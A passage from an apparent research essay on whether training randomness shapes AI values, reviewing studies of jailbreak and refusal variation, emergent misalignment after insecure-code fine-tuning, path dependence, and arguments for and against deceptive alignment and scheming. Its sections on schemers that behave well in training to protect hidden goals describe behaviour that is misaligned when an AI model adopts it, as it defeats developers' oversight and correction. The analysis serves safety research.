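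These agents had different training goals as well as different random starts, so the experiment does not measure the effect of chance. It does suggest that a maze agent's preferences can be stable enough to count as very simple values in the behavioural sense. Step 3 is therefore true of at least some systems, but it is less clear how far it extends. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything general, and few tasks outside a toy maze offer pure red and pure green as interchangeable clues.

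### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

Language models learn from far more varied data, but their biases can also differ between training runs. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then trained a small network on top of each copy to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence such as "The engineer told the client that she was late", a biased system is less likely to link "she" to the engineer.

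They tested the systems on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's leaning towards men or women in each occupation and the actual share of men and women in that job in the United States. A score of 0 means the system's leanings are unrelated to the job statistics, and a score of 1 means they follow the statistics perfectly.

Accuracy was about the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this spread comes from the small network, which Sellam and colleagues trained five times for each copy of BERT, but they attribute a large part to the pretraining seed. Someone who chose among the 25 copies by accuracy would not have known how biased their copy was.

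Changing the training data also reduced the bias. After 50,000 more training steps on text in which the researchers had randomly swapped "he" and "she", the average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the 25 copies improved.

The bias score measures an association that BERT learned from text. This association is a borderline case of a value, because it is closer to a belief about the world than to a preference, and BERT does not choose or refuse anything. But if a company used such a model to sort job applications, the association would affect how the system treated applicants, and the seed would partly determine how much.

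### Which requests a model refuses

Refusal is closer to what people mean by a chatbot's values, because developers train it deliberately. The most thorough study of how it varies between runs is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested 150 models with a billion weights each. (A jailbreak is a way of wording a harmful request so that a model answers it despite its safety training.)

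Chang and colleagues started from 75 pretrained models that another group had released. The models covered 25 data recipes, meaning different choices of source text and filtering, with three pretraining seeds for each. Every model had trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers gave each model the same safety post-training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. They then collected 20 answers from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 harmful requests, and had another model judge whether each answer was a refusal.

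This gives every model a profile, which lists how often it fails to refuse each request. To compare two models, they calculated the correlation $r$ between their profiles. With only 20 answers per request, luck would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected for it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, which measure how closely a model's profile from one half of its answers matches its profile from the other half. If the raw correlation is 0.78 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.82.

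The table shows the average corrected correlation for three kinds of model pair. The last column shows, among the requests that one model answers at least nine times in ten, the share that the other model also answers that often.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Shared weak points |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% |
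| The same data, with a different pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The squared correlation between two models' refusal profiles gives the share of the variation in one that the other can account for. This share is 97% for two models from the same pretraining run, 66% when the pretraining seed differs, and 61% when the data differs as well. So changing the seed affects the pattern of refusals much more than also changing the data.

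The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two also appeared when Chang and colleagues used a second set of safety data, and when two of them judged 1,200 answers by hand without knowing which model had produced them. Given a model with one post-training seed, the researchers could use its profile to pick out its sibling from the same pretraining run among all 75 candidates every time. They succeeded 98% of the time with 50 randomly chosen requests instead of the full set.

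The practical differences are smaller than the fingerprints suggest. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of requests that one model most often failed to refuse and tried them on other models. A model from a different pretraining run on the same data failed to refuse them only about 7% less often. The models agree partly because some requests are harder than others for every model to refuse. When the researchers removed this shared difficulty from a subset of the requests, the gap between siblings and models from different seeds grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

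All 150 models had learned to refuse harmful requests, but different wordings got past different models. The general tendency to refuse is a value in the behavioural sense. The specific wordings that get past it are closer to surface behaviour, just as two honest people may fall for different tricks. These differences are therefore strong evidence for step 2, that the solutions behave differently, and weaker evidence for step 3.

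### How often a model refuses

The overall refusal rate is a better measure of how strong this value is in a model, and here the data mattered more. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the average rate between models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

This does not contradict the finding about profiles, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level. Suppose model A answers three harmful requests 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and model B answers them 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Model B is less safe, but the correlation is 1 because each of its rates is 20 points higher than A's. Model C, which answers them 70%, 40% and 10% of the time, has the same average as A but a correlation with it of −1. A data recipe can raise or lower all of a model's rates together without changing which requests it answers most often.

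The three shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes. The data's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70% and the pretraining run's from 16% to 59%, so the data may not matter more than the pretraining run. Together, the two sources of chance account for about half of the variation. If a developer trained one model on each of two recipes to see which was safer, they would pick the wrong recipe 23% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe.

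The shares also depend on how different the recipes are. All 25 are ordinary collections of text, and every model then received the same safety training. If some models had received no safety training, the choice of data would presumably have explained far more of the variation.

(The judge also missed many refusals. It put the average rate of answering at 53%, which Chang and colleagues reduced to 28% after checking a sample of its decisions.)

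### Running the same seed again

The results so far compare models trained from different seeds. To find out whether the seed determines a model's refusals, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the released models twice more from its own seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The new runs differed from the original only in their hardware, their software and the rounding differences that arise on any GPU. The table gives the average correlations between refusal profiles for this data recipe.

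| Pretraining of the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One run, shared by both | 0.985 |
| Two runs from the same seed | 0.844 |
| Two runs from different seeds | 0.814 |

Models trained with the same seed were only slightly more similar than models trained with different seeds. Even the two reruns on the same hardware and software correlated at only 0.851. This matches what Summers and Dinneen found when they changed one bit in small networks.

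Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each combined the starting weights of one released run with the data order of another. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only their starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only their data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

This is direct evidence against the popular summary of the lottery ticket hypothesis. If the starting weights decided what a model refuses, runs with the same starting weights should have more similar refusals than runs with different ones, but they didn't. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of pretraining runs, and the starting weights could still affect the model in ways that its refusals don't show.

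For a developer, the result means that nobody could look up a "safe seed" and reuse it on another cluster of machines.

A billion weights is small by current standards. Chang and colleagues also found a gap between siblings and models from different seeds at smaller sizes. It was 0.20 at 150 million weights and 0.21 at 300 million, compared with 0.17 at a billion on the same data. These sizes cover too small a range to show whether the gap closes in models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study with larger models would be expensive, since another group's pretraining runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. The study's post-training also stopped before reinforcement learning, which developers of current chatbots use heavily.

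### Chance in later training

A company that builds several chatbots on one pretrained model only has to deal with the randomness of later training. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, that randomness hardly changed which requests a model refused, but it can affect other behaviour more.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing the model's answers to a neutral question and to one designed to trigger the bias.

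The scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were stable, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The pattern averaged over the three seeds only moderately resembled that of the original, fully fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the fine-tuning data, so each pretrained model also learned from the other's examples. The resulting models resembled those built on the same pretrained model more than those fine-tuned on the same data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, and conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. However, the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and data as well as in their seeds, so the result is not evidence that chance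 in pretraining shapes the biases.

A framing effect is a stable flaw in how a model makes choices. It shows what can mislead the model but doesn't reveal the model's goals, since models with very different values could share the same flaw.

Fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken its safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much this depends on the random seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many they fulfilled.

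Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination. Results varied most between seeds when the Llama model had trained on one of the collections for four epochs. The five versions fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests.

Some of that spread is probably chance, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random gets a different score each time. With 440 requests and an average of about 78%, this alone could give a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, and five scores would then typically span about 4.6 points. The 9-point gap is about twice that, but it is also the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured. The seed probably affects how much of its safety training a model loses, but in these experiments it did not affect whether the model lost any.

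The content of the examples mattered more. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own, fine-tuning did much less damage.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

When developers fine-tune a chatbot to write code with hidden security flaws, it sometimes also starts to give hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is the closest to a change of values of all the behaviours researchers have compared between language models trained with different random seeds, because it appears in many unrelated situations.

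This case also has the best evidence from large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each. They trained every model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to distinguish the effect of the security flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment.

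Two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The table shows how many points lower each model scored when trained on insecure code than when trained on secure code. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Weights, in billions | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
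| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The effect went in the same direction with both seeds in all five models, so these results don't show that chance decided whether three of the models became misaligned. Some of the differences that missed statistical significance were about as large as others that reached it. For example, Qwen3-235B's 1.02 counted as misalignment but Llama's 0.99 did not. The strength of the effect clearly varied, and in some models it was two or three times as strong with one seed as with the other. Two seeds per model are too few to show how wide the full spread is.

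The timing of misalignment also varied by seed in Qwen3-235B, where it appeared after step 24 of 40 with one seed and after step 12 with the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it appeared after step 8 with both seeds.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports results for three seeds after training on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time at step 180, and 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% at step 375. The original model never gave one. The highest rate at each step is more than twice the lowest, but the margins of error are so wide (0.25% to 11.75% for the first figure) that the seeds may not differ at all.

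Chance could also help, if some runs learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such runs. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training to try to steer the model to a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere.

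They found no meaningful cases. Some pairs seemed to differ at first, but the gaps shrank as the researchers asked more questions, which suggests they were mostly measurement noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all produce misalignment. If the solutions did differ, step 1 would hold here while step 3 fails. However, they varied the schedule, not the seed, and tested only one model and one dataset.

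An informal check also gives a little evidence about what happens inside such models. A researcher fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on bad medical advice with three seeds each, and listed the 200 internal features that changed most in each run. The three Llama runs shared 145 of these features, and the three Qwen runs shared 158. The researcher had already linked ten features in each model to misalignment. All ten Llama features were on every Llama list. Five of the Qwen features were on every Qwen list, and nine were on at least two. So runs of the same model seem to become misaligned in much the same way, as one would expect if the pretrained model already contains the features and fine-tuning strengthens them.

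### Stated opinions

A more obvious way to find out what a model values is to ask it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this with multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They post-trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on reworded versions of the questions, with the Democratic answer in anything from 0% to 100% of the examples. If $n_D$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of questions on which a finished model gives the Democratic and the Republican answer, its score is

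$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

A model that gives 120 Democratic answers and 80 Republican ones scores 0.6.

The post-training was repeated with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds, and the answers the model sampled during reinforcement learning. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Changing the mix of examples had a far greater effect. One Llama model's score rose from 0.00 to 0.99 as its examples went from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic.

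Reinforcement learning may add to the randomness. In two of the three models, the spread was 0.064 when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.033 and 0.023 with supervised fine-tuning alone. In the third model, the spread was smaller with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the increase in the first two occurs because the model learns from its own sampled answers.

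However, these scores are poor evidence of the models' values. When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, training on more Democratic examples usually made the models look more Republican. The models had partly learned to choose high or low option numbers, regardless of the options' content.

The problem also appears in models that had none of this opinion training. Liu and colleagues gave three ordinary instruction-tuned models five versions of the same questions. When the options were reversed, each model's answers differed from its answers to the other versions on about half of the questions. A survey like this can show that a seed barely changes which option a model picks, but a choice that depends on the order of the options is surface behaviour.

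## Whether a model's values depend on the path its training took

Chance has much of its effect early in a training run, when changing a single weight can still change the outcome. Whether this matters for a model's values depends on how much of its early learning lasts to the end of training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post, describes path dependence as high if small changes to training can alter how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and low if similar training runs produce much the same model regardless of what was learned first.

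### Two tests that can disagree

The post suggests measuring path dependence by how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, or by how well one finished model predicts another from a slightly different run. It leaves open whether these measures are opposite ends of a single scale. They may be, because if random differences early in training persist, a run's outcome would be easy to predict from its own midpoint but hard to predict from a similar run.

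A small model shows that it need not be. Suppose training can give a network either rule A or rule B. Early on, the network learns A with probability $p$. Later, with probability $r$, it discards its rule and learns one afresh, and this time gets A with probability $q$. The half-trained and finished networks then have the same rule with probability

$$P_{\text{time}} = (1-r) + r\,[\,pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,]$$

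A finished network has rule A with probability $a = (1-r)p + rq$, so two finished networks from separate runs agree with probability

$$P_{\text{runs}} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

The table gives both probabilities for four extreme cases. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Early training | Late training | Half-trained matches finished | Two finished networks match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, equally often | Keeps the early rule | 100% | 50% |
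| A or B, equally often | Always replaces it with A | 50% | 100% |
| Always A | Keeps the early rule | 100% | 100% |
| A or B, equally often | Picks again, equally often | 50% | 50% |

Real training has produced results similar to the first two rows. Juneja and colleagues' BERT models resemble the first, because those near the centre of either cluster settled further into it as training continued. Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia models resemble the second, because they all preferred the wrong name early on and then reversed that preference. Evan Hubinger allows for the third row as well in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022).

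The argument from randomness holds only if the second test fails for values, as it does in the first and last rows. A developer could catch a bad run halfway through in the first case but not in the last.

People also disagree about what counts as path dependence. In the discussion under the post, one commenter described an online demonstration with a small network, 500 neurons wide. Penalising large weights for only the first 100 steps or so changed how the network divided up its inputs, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter argued that a process can be highly path dependent even if practically every random start leads to the same end state, because a simple nudge can produce an outcome that random starts would reach once in $10^{15}$ runs. Another commenter agreed on the facts but would not call this path dependence, since the path hardly matters across the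 runs that training normally produces. The second usage is the relevant one for the argument from randomness, because a network that someone can redirect on purpose may still be insensitive to its seed.

### How early learning could last

The post gives several mechanisms for strong dependence. The simplest is that a feature learned early removes the pressure to learn an alternative.

Suppose every training example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and contains two clues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that both always equal the label. The network's output is $a x_1 + b x_2$, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$. Each step of gradient descent raises both weights by

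$$\eta\,(1 - a - b)$$

so neither weight grows once they add up to 1. Now suppose the second clue is harder to detect, and the network can use it only after $a$ has already reached 0.95. An error of 0.05 remains, the two weights share it equally, and training ends with $a = 0.975$ and $b = 0.025$. If the network had detected the second clue first, the numbers would be the other way round. Both versions have zero loss, and they give opposite answers whenever the clues conflict.

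Early features can also lead to stable end states that exclude one another. In one of the post's diagrams, feature A makes C easier to learn, B makes D easier, and a network can't have both C and D. If D is associated with deception and C with accepting correction, an inspector who finds A or B early in training can tell which will develop. Third, some features are built from many parts that are useless on their own. Gradient descent is unlikely to assemble such a feature unless earlier learning has, by chance, already produced most of the parts.

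As evidence, Hubinger cites McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models and reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes learns a task and sometimes learns almost nothing. Both show that runs differ, but neither shows by itself that early learning caused the difference. Failing to learn a task is also different from learning one of two equally good rules.

Reinforcement learning gives early habits an extra way to last, because the model's actions determine what data it sees next. An agent that starts out heading for gems will collect more experience of gems. One commenter on the post expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety, and did not expect it in ordinary pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model does.

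Longer pretraining might also make fine-tuning less path-dependent. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023) compares BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often have loss barriers between them, while fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa do not. The author suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run uses it. Since the largest language models of the time went through their data only about once, the author guesses that they were more like BERT. The author labelled this speculative, and it has not held up well as a general rule. Kwok and colleagues later found that more pretraining led to higher barriers in OLMo-1B and, on two tasks, in BERT itself.

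### How later training could erase it

In the two-clue network, weight decay is enough to undo the effect of the order in which the clues are learned. The loss moves both weights by the same amount, so weight decay shrinks the difference between them just as it would shrink a single weight. At settings where weight decay alone would leave about 8% of a starting weight after 50,000 steps, the difference falls from 0.95 to 0.08, and the weights end at about 0.54 and 0.46. The network that learned the second clue first ends up with nearly the same pair. Every mixture of the two clues fits the data, so weight decay can move the network from one mixture to another without raising the loss. Two solutions in a deep network may not be connected in this way. However, a commenter under the 2022 post pointed out that developers train all large models with an optimiser that includes weight decay, so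 conclusions about plain gradient descent may not apply to them.

Training can also erase early learning more completely, through a late reorganisation that replaces the early circuits. Hubinger's example is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic problems learns nothing general for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm, regardless of what it had learned before. But arithmetic has one exact answer, and finding it improves the network's performance. When two sets of values earn the same reward, there is no comparable pressure to replace one with the other.

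The most ambitious case for weak dependence is that training resembles drawing weights at random until some draw fits the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, start from the probability $P(f)$ that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. If a function fits the training set $S$, the chance that random drawing would end with it is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

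where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Say that random weights compute rule A six times in a million, rule B twice and rule C twice, and that no other rule fits the data. Random drawing would then end with A 60% of the time and with B and C 20% of the time each.

Mingard and colleagues compared this with how often real training finds each function. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class tasks, such as classifying film reviews or images of digits. They usually stopped each run at the first epoch in which the network got every training example right. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels on a test set. They estimated $P_B$ using Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

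The two probabilities matched closely for several types of network and optimiser. $P_B$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude and was much higher for simple functions with few errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up so much of the space of weights, and that gradient descent adds smaller effects, which depend on settings such as the batch size and learning rate. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), mentions potential evidence that training sometimes departs from random sampling.

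In *Loss landscapes are all you need*, Chiang and colleagues used networks found without gradient descent to argue that gradient descent's particular biases are not needed to explain generalisation. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

If training were a perfect random sampler, the proportion of runs that end with each rule would be predictable, but two runs could still end with different rules. In the example with three rules, they would agree only $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$ of the time. Runs agree consistently only when one function has nearly all the probability. So Mingard and colleagues' result, which Hubinger counts as evidence for a world in which all paths converge on essentially the same solution, does not establish that they do.

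The result also doesn't show what happens within a run, because the measured probability is an average over all starting weights. Mingard and colleagues describe this probability as a measure of the size of a function's basin of attraction. Each run's outcome could be fixed in its first few steps, as in the first row of the table, and the averages would still match if the basins had the right sizes. They also compared functions only by their labels on a test set, so two networks that gave the same labels there but behaved differently on other inputs would count as the same function.

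A commenter under the 2022 post guessed that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal features. The evidence from repeated training runs fits this quite well, although larger Pythia models became more alike late in training, which suggests that path dependence may weaken with size. Other commenters objected to asking which "world" we live in, because some training processes are probably much more path dependent than others.

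### What each view implies for deceptive alignment

Hubinger's talk is about how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model has a long-term goal other than the intended one, and it behaves well in training because it can pursue that goal only if training leaves it intact. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. A deceptively aligned model would then behave identically in training to an internally aligned model, which has the intended goal itself, and a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is to find out what the developers want and do it.

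Under strong path dependence, the most likely kind is the one that training can reach by the easiest steps. The model starts with proxies, rough goals that go along with reward. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. From there, Hubinger compares three routes:

- To become internally aligned, the model must perfect its proxies before it learns that it is being trained. Hubinger thinks this order unlikely, because each refinement of a proxy gains less than the one before, while learning about the world keeps paying off.
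- To become corrigibly aligned, the model must replace its proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. A pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways (a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow a human), and training has to correct each of them.
- To become deceptively aligned, the model only has to extend a proxy into the future. If it aims for coins in the long run and understands its training, giving the developers what they want is the best way to get coins later.

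The third change immediately makes the model perform as well as its understanding allows. After that, training puts almost no pressure on the goal to change, because every long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour, so the model would keep whatever proxy it happened to have. Hubinger does not argue from random seeds, but if chance influenced the early proxies, this process could make that influence permanent. Early values might also persist in another way. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that a model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its conduct in training would shape later models.

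If path dependence is weak, the route training takes doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. Only one goal matches the intended one exactly, and a model can point to that goal in somewhat more ways, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal. The simplest deceptive model therefore needs a shorter description than the honest models, and the gap grows as the intended goal gets more complicated. Speed favours the honest models, because a deceptive one has to work out each time that cooperation serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this helps much, because the smallest models that could fit the training data in a translation experiment generalised worst.

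Hubinger leaned slightly towards weak path dependence but expected deception by default either way, so that conclusion does not require training to be unpredictable. How strongly training favours deception matters more. Hubinger measures this in bits, each a factor of two. Hubinger thinks developers might be able to overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, which makes an honest model about a thousand times less likely than a deceptive one. A disadvantage of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

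If a model's values depend strongly on its training path, developers can inspect and correct its proxies early, before it has any reason to hide them. If the dependence is weak, a reorganisation late in training may make that early inspection worthless. But according to the 2022 post, strong dependence would also make it harder for one laboratory to reuse another's safe training method without copying it very exactly.

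All of this reasoning is about idealised models. Hubinger considers only one route to each kind, calls the result a simplified story and expects real systems to be a mixture.

### Why trained preferences might be hard to foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026), but their reasons have little to do with random seeds.

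Yudkowsky and Soares draw one reason from evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online companion, describes how squirrels came to hoard nuts. Planning for winter in order to pass on genes takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before they could have one. They evolved a crude urge to hoard instead. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to similarly produce whatever drives are easiest to build and immediately useful. A superintelligent system might then inherit a jumble of such drives from its simpler stages. The training data also fit "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say it was helpful" equally well.

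Another reason is that the same drives can produce different behaviour when circumstances change. Humans, for example, now eat very differently from their ancestors. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a chatbot's friendliness as a balance between many internal forces, which could shift if the system became more intelligent or gained control over its own inputs. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's core claim: we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want outside its training context.

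These arguments would apply just as well if every seed gave exactly the same model. Ambiguous data can lead to a consistent result. In an example from Hubinger's talk, colour and shape always go together in the training images, and the classifier consistently learns colour. The maze agents split between colours, so ambiguous data can also lead to results that vary.

The squirrel story depends on the path training takes, because shallow early drives must survive as the system becomes more capable. A late reorganisation of the kind seen in grokking would weaken the story. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as only one example of how things could go wrong, and their worry about changed circumstances would remain.

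### The dispute over counting arguments

*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how someone could be confident that an AI's preferences will be bad while calling them unpredictable. You can be almost certain that your ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. This is a counting argument. In the general form given by *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

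In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applies this to deceptively aligned models, which he calls schemers. A schemer can earn a high reward with a very wide range of goals, while other models need fairly specific ones, so there are in a sense more schemers for training to find. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless something rules it out. He admits this is "not especially principled".

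Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

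$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

Almost all functions that fit the training data give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the trained network generalised to new ones. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so an inability to do so does not explain this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

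Belrose and Pope object to relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility equal probability when we know no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. It would be wrong, for example, to treat every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, because a die practically never stops on a corner. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal and that training could set to anything. In their view, goals are a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and the behaviour comes from the training data. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

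Commenters replied that a sound counting argument weights each possibility by its probability. The chance of getting some member of a class of functions is

$$P(\text{class} \mid S) = \sum_{f \in \text{class}} P(f \mid S)$$

Suppose there are a million scheming functions and one honest function, which has a probability of 1%. If each scheming function has a probability of one in a billion, the honest one is ten times as likely as all of them together. If each has a probability of one in ten million, the scheming functions together are ten times as likely as the honest one. Mingard and colleagues' results show how unequal these probabilities can be. This supports Belrose and Pope's case against simple counting, and also explains how a count weighted by probability can be consistent with networks that generalise. One critic asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weighting.

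The same critic pointed to the coin-seeking agents. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make them go for the coin, although astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter answered that such agents are far too simple to scheme, whereas in a system that can scheme, every long-term goal fits the training data. The comparison with addition fails here because the first new problem exposes a network that has only memorised its examples, but a schemer would pass any test that it could not distinguish from training.

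So Belrose and Pope have shown that the existence of many possible bad goals does not by itself make a bad goal likely. Neither they nor their critics have measured the weighted sum, so it could still be large. If it turned out to favour schemers overwhelmingly, the random seed would hardly affect whether a run produced one, though it might still affect the schemer's goal.

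## Predicting and steering values when runs differ

A developer can change which outcomes are common without knowing which one the next training run will produce. Step 4 of the argument from randomness concludes that developers can neither predict nor steer a model's values, but the part about steering doesn't follow, even if chance strongly affects how each model behaves.

### Moving the whole spread

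Let $V$ measure how badly a finished model behaves, for instance the share of test situations in which it deceives its user. We can split it into two parts:

$$V = m(d) + u$$

Here $d$ is everything the developer chooses, such as the data and the training method; $m(d)$ is the average result over all seeds; and $u$ is the part of the result that depends on chance. The developer can lower $m(d)$ without knowing $u$ in advance.

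Suppose that $V$ follows a bell curve across seeds and that a run counts as bad if its $V$ is more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of runs are then bad. If better data lowers the average by one standard deviation and the cutoff stays fixed, only 0.13% are bad, about one-seventeenth as many. Narrowing the spread by a third instead would have the same effect. Lower learning rates can reduce part of the spread, but they often worsen performance. Neither change would let anyone predict which runs will be bad.

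Real interventions can work better with some seeds than with others. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT on text with swapped pronouns, the average bias score fell, but a few copies did not improve. The worst runs may also not follow the same bell curve as the rest. If one run in 500 learns a different rule, as the one maze agent in 512 perhaps did, lowering the average of the ordinary runs may not change that rate.

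Shifting the odds is also not enough when a single bad training run could do great harm. A company may deploy a million copies of a finished model, but they all come from one training run and share the same weights, so their faults don't average out. Training more models increases the risk. If each run has a 1 in 500 chance of going badly wrong, 100 independent runs have an 18% chance of including at least one that does.

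### How many trial runs a rare outcome takes

A developer might hope to measure such a rate by training the same model many times and examining each one. If a share $p$ of runs go wrong, the chance that $n$ trial runs include at least one bad case is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1/500$ and 20 trial runs, this is $1 - 0.998^{20}$, or about 4%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a case, the developer needs

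$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which comes to about 1,500 runs. The last column of the table prices each run at 20,000 hours on one H100, a GPU made for AI work. That is roughly what Geodesic Research, a small safety group, spent on each of its models with 6.9 billion weights.

| Share of runs that go wrong | Chance that 20 runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance | GPU-hours for those runs |
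|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 | 580,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 | 6 million |
| 1 in 500 | 4% | 1,497 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 29,956 | 600 million |

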